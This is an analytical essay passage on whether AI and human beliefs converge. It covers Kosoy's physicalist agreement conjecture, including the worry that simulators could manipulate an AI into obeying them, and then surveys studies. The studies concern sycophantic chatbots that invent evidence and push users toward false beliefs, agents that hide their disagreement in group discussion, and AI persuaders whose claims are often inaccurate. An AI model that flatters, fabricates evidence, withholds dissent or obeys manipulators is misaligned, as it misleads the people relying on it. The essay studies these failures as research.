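The framework's treatment of memory seems to create another difficulty. An agent could never trust its memory, and so could not learn, if someone might be simulating it with false memories. Kosoy and Appel therefore let an agent's policy determine its action after a history only if the universe also ran the agent at every earlier point in that history. Suppose the simulators start their simulation on the day Bob switches on his AI. The AI's whole history takes place inside the simulation, but Bob remembers 40 earlier years that universe A never ran. Under this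 rule, the AI treats its choices in universe A as its own, while Bob treats the simulated Bob's behaviour as outside his control. The simulators would have to simulate Bob's whole life to avoid this difference.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Alice and Bob give universe A similar credence. If universe A took 590 bits instead of 610, both would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. An AI that then obeyed the simulators could still satisfy Criterion A, because Bob would believe the same thing. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that simulators could still try to manipulate physicalist agents, but they expect this to be much less of a threat because the simulation hypothesis no longer benefits from a shorter bridge rule.

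### Similar priors and shared evidence

Kosoy expects the user's prior to differ from the AI's roughly the way universal priors on different machines do. She hopes the translation between them is not too complex.

Even a short translation allows large disagreements. If a hypothesis can be up to 10 bits longer or shorter for the AI than for Bob, their odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. Bob could give odds of 1,000 to 1 against universe A while his AI gives 1,000 to 1 in favour of it. If no observation distinguishes universe A from the ordinary universe, this difference will never shrink.

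Shared observations can bring the agents together only on questions that those observations help to answer, and they did not help with the hidden valve. Alice and Bob could both be physicalists and still disagree about the valve forever, because their different priors about the wiring have nothing to do with bridge rules.

It is also unclear what it means to share "most" evidence. Suppose Bob and his AI have read the same million encrypted messages, but only the AI has seen the short key that decodes them. They share nearly all their evidence if we count it in bits, but they have very different beliefs about the contents of the messages. A theorem would need either to limit how much the unshared evidence could change each agent's beliefs or to require the agents to communicate. If it required communication, it would also need assumptions about what the agents know about each other, as Aumann's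 theorem does.

A person and an AI would probably each have a lot of evidence that the other doesn't. Bob has a lifetime of memories, and the AI may have read far more than he has. Criterion A allows the AI to have extra evidence. But if Bob has relevant evidence that the AI lacks, the AI could start from his prior and still reach conclusions that he has good reason to reject.

### Traps

In many learning problems, a difference between priors matters only for a while, since an agent observes the results of its mistakes and does better next time. Kosoy accepts that this doesn't work if the environment contains traps, because an agent can't correct a mistake whose consequences are permanent.

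Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every later day and the right door leads to 0. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. No agent can learn which door is better before choosing, so no agent can have low regret in both.

Now suppose Bob assigns probability 0.55 to the left door being the good one, and his AI assigns 0.45, so the AI chooses the door on the right. By Bob's beliefs, this choice is worth 0.45 a day, while the left door would have been worth 0.55. Bob and the AI will agree about the doors as soon as they see the reward, but that will be too late to help Bob.

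The loss here is small because the priors are close. In general, suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the AI maximises expected utility, and the total variation distance between its prior and Bob's is ε. The AI's evaluation of any policy then differs from Bob's by at most ε. The policy it chooses is therefore at most 2ε worse than Bob's favourite, according to his own beliefs. This holds whether or not there are traps.

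Kosoy says that traps make the difference between priors matter, "but perhaps not critically". The bound supports this if the priors are close in total variation distance, but priors that differ only by a short translation may not be. In the example with a 10-bit translation, Bob gave universe A a probability of about 0.001 and the AI gave it about 0.999, so the bound doesn't rule out the worst possible choice.

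Her fallback is to have the design rely more on the prior it infers for the user. If the AI adopted Bob's prior, the priors would be similar by construction. The conjecture would then matter less, but the design would depend on how accurately the AI could infer Bob's prior.

Kosoy also discusses a general method for dealing with traps, called *expanding the safety envelope*. The agent starts with actions it already knows are safe and uses what it learns from them to discover other safe actions. This would help an AI that disagreed with its user about unfamiliar actions, as long as the two agreed on the initial set of safe actions. She notes that with a rich prior, the agent could discover new safe actions only approximately.

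Traps may be especially common when an agent deals with other agents, because those agents remember what it does. If Bob's AI lies to a neighbour, it can't restart the relationship to find out what would have happened if it had been honest.

### Whether people are physicalist agents

The conjecture is about two physicalist agents, so it applies to an AI and its user only if both are physicalists. Kosoy leaves open whether the user is. People seem to reason like physicalists in some ways. For example, someone whose eyes are covered doesn't usually wonder whether the laws of physics have changed. But Kosoy and Appel thought people are probably not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special.

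A Cartesian agent might also become a physicalist by learning. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own source code and then use it to state physicalist hypotheses. But it might initially give those hypotheses very little weight.

Kosoy considers two other designs for the case where people are Cartesian. The AI could give the user's viewpoint the special place that a Cartesian agent gives its own, though Kosoy had only a rough sketch of how to do this. Or the AI could remain a physicalist and translate the user's goals into goals about computations. The conjecture covers neither design. Under the second design, the AI could disagree with its user for the same reasons that a physicalist disagrees with any Cartesian agent.

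A more specific reason to doubt that people fit the 2021 framework was that its agents had to obey the *monotonicity principle*, which says that an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. Suppose the green room is painful, so Alice would rather the universe did not run the green program. When the bell rings, {10, 11} passes the bridge transform's conditions, but so does {11}, which would mean that the green program is running. Alice can therefore never be sure that it isn't. She judges every policy by its worst case, and in the worst case the program she dislikes is always running, so disliking it can't affect her choices.

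The principle implies that death is the worst possible outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. It also implies that, for any physicalist agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of the universe, and creating another world never makes things worse, however much suffering it contains. Most people do not have such preferences. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that treating people as physicalists would require explaining how the principle could apply to them, and that every explanation she could imagine was hard to accept.

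A revised bridge transform, which Kosoy devised and her collaborators published in 2025, removes the restriction. Roughly, it keeps only the contributions with the largest sets α, where the universe runs the fewest programs. When the bell rings, it keeps {10, 11} and discards {11}. Alice can then conclude that the universe is not running the green program, and she can prefer that it not run. People who would rather some computations not happen can therefore count as physicalist agents, which removes a major objection to applying the conjecture to them.

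The repair creates a problem for agreement. Under the original transform, an agent with a more precise hypothesis reached conclusions that an agent with a vaguer one had left open. This is no longer always true. Suppose Alice is certain that the green program's output is 1, while Bob doesn't know its output. The revised transform implies that the program is running under Alice's hypothesis and that it isn't running under Bob's, whereas the original would have left both possibilities open for Bob. A difference in what two agents know about mathematics can now lead them to opposite conclusions about which computations exist, and they may care about those computations directly.

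### What a theorem would have to specify

The conjecture is about posteriors, but Kosoy adds in a footnote that infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real update rule, so there is no well-defined posterior in general. A physicalist agent chooses a policy at the start that covers everything it might observe. When Alice sees a red room, she follows her policy for red rooms. She may act as though she had ruled out the universes in which she sees only a green room, but she chose her policy with those universes in mind too.

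Kosoy says she means "posteriors" in some behavioural sense but doesn't define it. One possible definition is that two agents agree after a given history if, for every goal they might have, a policy that is nearly best by one agent's beliefs is nearly best by the other's. If the goals concerned only future observations, this would amount to making similar forecasts. But one reason for developing physicalism was to let agents care about things they never observe. A definition that covered such goals would require agreement about hidden facts, which shared evidence may never settle.

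The table compares the conjecture with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

| | Merging theorem of 1962 | Physicalist Agreement Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | Neither gives probability zero to an event that the other considers possible | "Similar" |
| Evidence | The same stream of observations | Mostly shared |
| What converges | Probabilities for all future events | "Posteriors", in a behavioural sense |
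| Exceptions | Streams with total probability zero under the agents' priors | Not stated |

A precise version of the conjecture would also need to specify the priors. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. She thought one could be built much like Solomonoff's, using programs that consult an oracle whose answers the hypothesis does not specify. The theorem would also need a measure of how similar two such priors are, and either a way to exclude traps or a limit on the harm they can do before the agents converge.

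Kosoy stated the conjecture informally, with the argument about simulations but no proof. When she reviewed her research programme around the end of 2024, she listed the solution to the monotonicity problem and new work on quantum mechanics, infra-Bayesian bandits, bargaining between agents and the running time of programs, but no agreement theorem.

The 2025 work that introduced the revised transform identified the lack of a learning theory as the framework's biggest remaining gap. The framework still lacked a suitable definition of regret for physicalist agents and proofs that they could keep their regret low. Without these, it is hard to show that even one physicalist agent learns from its evidence, let alone that two learn the same thing.

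Kosoy described to Filan a simple case where she expected such a proof to be possible. If an agent can, with almost no loss, do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Two agents who could both do this would learn the same answer, even from different priors, as long as neither had ruled that answer out. Cases where no such experiment exists are harder, including a simulation that is accurate until the AI does something irreversible.

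## Tests with people and language models, up to 2026

Experiments can show which of a theorem's assumptions real agents meet and how much goes wrong when an assumption fails, though they can't refute the theorem itself.

### People who see one another's opinions

The dialogue theorem predicts that people with a common prior will agree if they keep exchanging opinions. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, tested a version of this with a prior that all the subjects knew. Each subject acted on some private information. The experimenters then published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, the subjects acted again, and the process repeated. Ideal Bayesians would eventually pool all their information this way.

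To make full use of a published average of beliefs, people have to work out what evidence could have produced it. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. Three people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and state a probability that the urn is mostly red. Anyone who drew red says 2/3, and anyone who drew blue says 1/3. If the published average is 2/3, all three must have drawn red, so each should move to 8/9. Someone who only moved toward the average would stay at 2/3.

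McKelvey and Page found that the theory roughly predicted their subjects' behavior. But the subjects pooled only part of their information, and their inferences were clearly less efficient than those of ideal Bayesians.

One reason may be that people react too little to evidence. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, found that people learning political facts updated by about 73 percent of what Bayes' rule requires. When the information fitted what they already believed, he could not distinguish their learning from Bayesian updating.

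If two people watch the same evidence, this caution only delays their agreement. It does more damage when they learn from each other's opinions. Suppose the 73 percent applies to log odds, and Alice sees evidence that favours a claim by 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, she should report a probability of 0.90, but she reports 0.83. Bob takes her for an ideal Bayesian and infers that her evidence was only about 5 to 1. Then he underreacts too, and updates by only about 3.2 to 1. The theorem assumes common knowledge that both agents update correctly, but here neither does, and Bob is wrong about how Alice updates. If he knew how cautious she was, he could at least correct for her underreaction.

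People may also treat an opinion differently from other evidence. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2021), subjects estimated how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others. Partway through, each subject began to see the changing estimates of a counterpart who had performed similarly. Subjects responded to these estimates very asymmetrically, which severely amplified their initial biases. Objective public signals did not have this effect. Sharing opinions can therefore make people's beliefs more biased when they care what the answer is.

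Traders can exchange information through prices instead of stated opinions. In 1988 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported that laboratory markets had pooled what the traders knew. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, could not replicate this result, although a new market structure did pool the traders' information. How well people pool information seems to depend on the rules for exchanging it as well as on how they reason.

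### Whether language models respond only to evidence

A Bayesian can't predict which way her own opinion will move, because if she expected to become more confident, she should be more confident already. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to test language models. It compares a model's stated belief before and after extended reasoning or exposure to evidence, and fits a straight line that uses the starting belief to predict the change. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. If beliefs that start at 0.7 rise to 0.75 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.3 fall to 0.25, the slope is 0.25, which indicates that the model is entrenching its initial beliefs.

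The test does not require knowing the correct answers. But a model can pass it without being Bayesian, since a model that never changed its beliefs would also have a slope of zero.

Language models also respond to things that are not evidence. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) cites earlier findings that incidental features of a prompt can bias a model's predictions and that models' probabilities are not automatically calibrated. It also cites work on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as a reason to study agents whose reports lean toward the previous speaker's.

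Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a prior of 0.5. Alice's evidence moves her to 0.8 and Bob's independent evidence moves him to 0.2, so their combined evidence supports 0.5. Alice reports her number first, and Bob replies with the midpoint of their two numbers, 0.5. She concludes that he has no evidence either way and stays at 0.8. If she knew that he averages, she could work out that his own number was 0.2 and move to 0.5. Bob's report is not honest in the theorem's sense, but it misleads only a listener who doesn't know how he produces it.

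### Discussion between models

Developers sometimes have several models, or several copies of one, debate a question before answering. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives conditions under which this does not help on average. It represents a model's belief as a weight on each possible answer. In each round, every model gives an answer at random according to its weights. Then, for each answer it receives from the others, it adds one unit to that answer's weight.

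Suppose Alice has a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so her belief in the correct answer is 0.6. She sees one answer from Bob, whose belief is also 0.6. If he answers correctly, which has probability 0.6, her belief rises to 4/6. Otherwise it falls to 3/6. Her average belief afterward is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. The theorem covers any case in which the average belief of the models whose answers an agent sees equals the agent's own belief.

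This result depends on Alice using Bob's answer to learn which answers others tend to give, rather than which answer is true. If she knew that Bob had independent evidence and was right 60 percent of the time, Bayes' rule would move her probability for the true answer to 0.69 when he was right and 0.5 when he was wrong. The average would be about 0.615, so the exchange would help slightly.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that it can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how models respond to one another.

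*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate raises the average belief in the correct answer if models weight answers by a confidence score that is higher for correct answers. If Bob's correct answers added 1.5 units and his wrong ones 0.5, Alice's average belief would rise from 0.6 to about 0.63. This works only if the confidence is informative, as with the calibrated forecasts in the protocols of Collina and colleagues.

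Experiments on *hidden profiles* test whether a discussion reaches the truth. Suppose three people must choose a town. All three know three advantages of East Town and one of North Hill, and each also knows one advantage of North Hill that the other two don't. Each counts three advantages against two and prefers East Town. If they pool what they know, North Hill wins four to three. *Consilience* (2026) describes a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments with people. Groups talked much more about facts everyone already knew than about facts only some members knew, and they were less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact.

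*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares people with copies of GPT-4.1 on three such tasks. People chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent afterward, compared with 60.4 percent when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents were right less than 1 percent of the time before discussion and 73.3 percent with all the facts, so they could do the reasoning. In discussion, they converged mainly on the shared information and failed to bring out the rest. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also reports a gap across 15 models on a larger set of these tasks. Groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, while a single agent with all the information was right 80.7 percent of the time.

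This can happen even when every assumption of Aumann's theorem holds. Agents who all recommend East Town already agree, just as the two agents with random digits agreed on 0 without using what they knew. The groups fail because nobody mentions the facts that matter. Better instructions or later models might fix this, so the experiments don't show a lasting limit on what such groups can do.

Agents may also hide their real opinions. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent has some search results that everyone can see and some documents that only it has found. In every round, it writes down a private estimate, publishes an answer, and chooses whether to share one of its documents. Researchers can detect hidden disagreement by comparing the estimate with the published answer. As the title indicates, groups gain less from discussion when agents hide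 their disagreement, which violates the assumption of honest reporting. If an agent copies the majority in public, the others learn nothing from its private documents and may count the majority's opinion twice. One weakness of the design is that the prompt also asks for the private estimate, so the estimate may not be what the model would have concluded on its own.

### The same errors in different models

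A person who gets the same answer from two models may take the second as confirmation of the first, but how much it confirms depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two models answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is correct 98 percent of the time. If they instead fail on exactly the same questions and pick the same wrong option on 87 percent of them, an answer they agree on is correct only 82 percent of the time, so the second model adds almost no evidence.

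*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds similar patterns on other tests. On one, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, models will become less useful for catching one another's mistakes as they improve.

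*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, and the errors that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were often confident. But one comparison rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant, and faulty questions could also explain some of the overlap.

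Models with similar training may have something like a common prior, so they can agree before they exchange any evidence. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which requires a common prior but not an accurate one. A user who asks two such models is mistaken if she treats the second answer as independent evidence.

### Users and models that learn from each other

A similar mistake can occur when a model and its users learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a group of one AI and N − 1 people who all take repeated noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and try to estimate it. In each round, the AI combines the people's estimates with its own, and each person combines the AI's estimate with theirs.

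The agents discount what they hear. The AI multiplies the confidence of each person's estimate by a trust factor λ1, and each person multiplies the confidence of the AI's estimate by λ2. People assume that the AI's estimate is independent of their own, but it already includes their earlier opinions. Each time an opinion goes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) · λ1 · λ2

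Everybody's estimate converges to the truth if this number is at most 1, but Qiu and colleagues prove that if it is above 1, then with probability one nobody's does. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. The weight of the real evidence then grows only linearly with time, while the weight of the echoes grows exponentially. At 1.1 per round trip, an early error has about 14,000 times its original weight after 100 round trips. The agents become very confident in an estimate that depends mostly on the noise in their first few measurements.

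The dialogue theorem assumes that each agent has correct beliefs about how the other's statements are produced. Bob therefore knows that Alice's second statement already takes his first into account, so he never mistakes his own opinion for new evidence. The assumption fails for the people in this model, who make that mistake in every round. They and the AI end up with the same beliefs, as epistemic alignment requires, but those beliefs are false.

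Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 users and an authority. The authority summarised the users' opinions on a topic and sent them the summary, and the users then revised their opinions. On all four topics, the users converged on a view near one extreme. But neither the users nor the authority received any new evidence about the topic, so we can't tell from the simulation whether evidence would have changed their minds.

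Qiu and colleagues also analyzed about 838,000 conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT, recorded over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downward after all three of the version changes they could examine. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures pointed toward less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Less variety also may not mean more agreement, because people can write about fewer topics without agreeing more about any of them.

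### Chatbots that flatter their users

The Human Line Project has collected reports of almost 300 people becoming very confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether flattery could do this to someone who reasons perfectly in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

In their model, a user starts with a probability of 1/2 for each of two claims, one true and one false. In every round she states one of the claims, chosen at random according to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the true claim. When it responds impartially, it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully. When it flatters her, it reports whatever best supports the claim she has just stated, even if it has to invent evidence.

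A naive user thinks that every response is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5. She becomes more than 99 percent confident in the claim once she has heard 12 more responses for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several rates of flattery. Users became this confident in half the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered, but very rarely with an impartial one. Flattery in 10 percent of responses was enough to make this outcome significantly more common.

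The user's own statements drive the process. Once she is almost certain of the false claim, she states it nearly every time. Every flattering response then supports it, as do 40 percent of the impartial ones, so her confidence tends to keep growing if more than a sixth of the responses are flattering. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of leading models' responses are flattering.

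Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the false claim, and a flattering chatbot can then mention that one. The user's confidence in the false claim still tends to grow if more than about 42 percent of the responses are flattering.

Chandra and colleagues also consider an informed user, who knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its responses and estimates from the conversation how often it flatters her. She becomes confident in the false claim much less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of the responses are flattering. When more than half are flattering, she notices the flattery and stops trusting the chatbot. If the chatbot selects among true facts instead of inventing evidence, she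 finds the flattery harder to detect.

But the martingale reasoning that proves the merging theorem also limits how often this can happen to her. Her odds for the false claim start at 1, and because her model of the chatbot is correct, their expected value never rises above 1 when the claim is false. They can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery that she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even if this happened very rarely, it would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

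The danger is much greater for the naive user. She applies Bayes' rule perfectly but has a false belief about how the chatbot produces its statements, so the same assumption fails again. The model does not show how often this happens to real people, who can learn about the world from other sources.

### Persuasion

An AI can also change people's minds by arguing for a position it was told to defend. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. In the first two experiments, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points, and debaters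 who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions raised it by about 8.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

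Two of the theorem's assumptions fail here, because the persuader does not report its own opinion and some of the evidence it offers is false. A listener who knows that the persuader would argue for the policy regardless should expect many supporting claims even if the policy is bad, so their number should hardly change her opinion. The comparison with a Bayesian is only approximate, because agreement with a policy depends on values as well as beliefs about facts.

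The effect extended to behaviour in the fourth experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These results are for a single conversation, and people who talk with an AI every day might be affected differently. The study also did not test conversations in which the AI reports its own probability and revises it in response to what the person says, which is the kind of exchange the agreement theorems describe.
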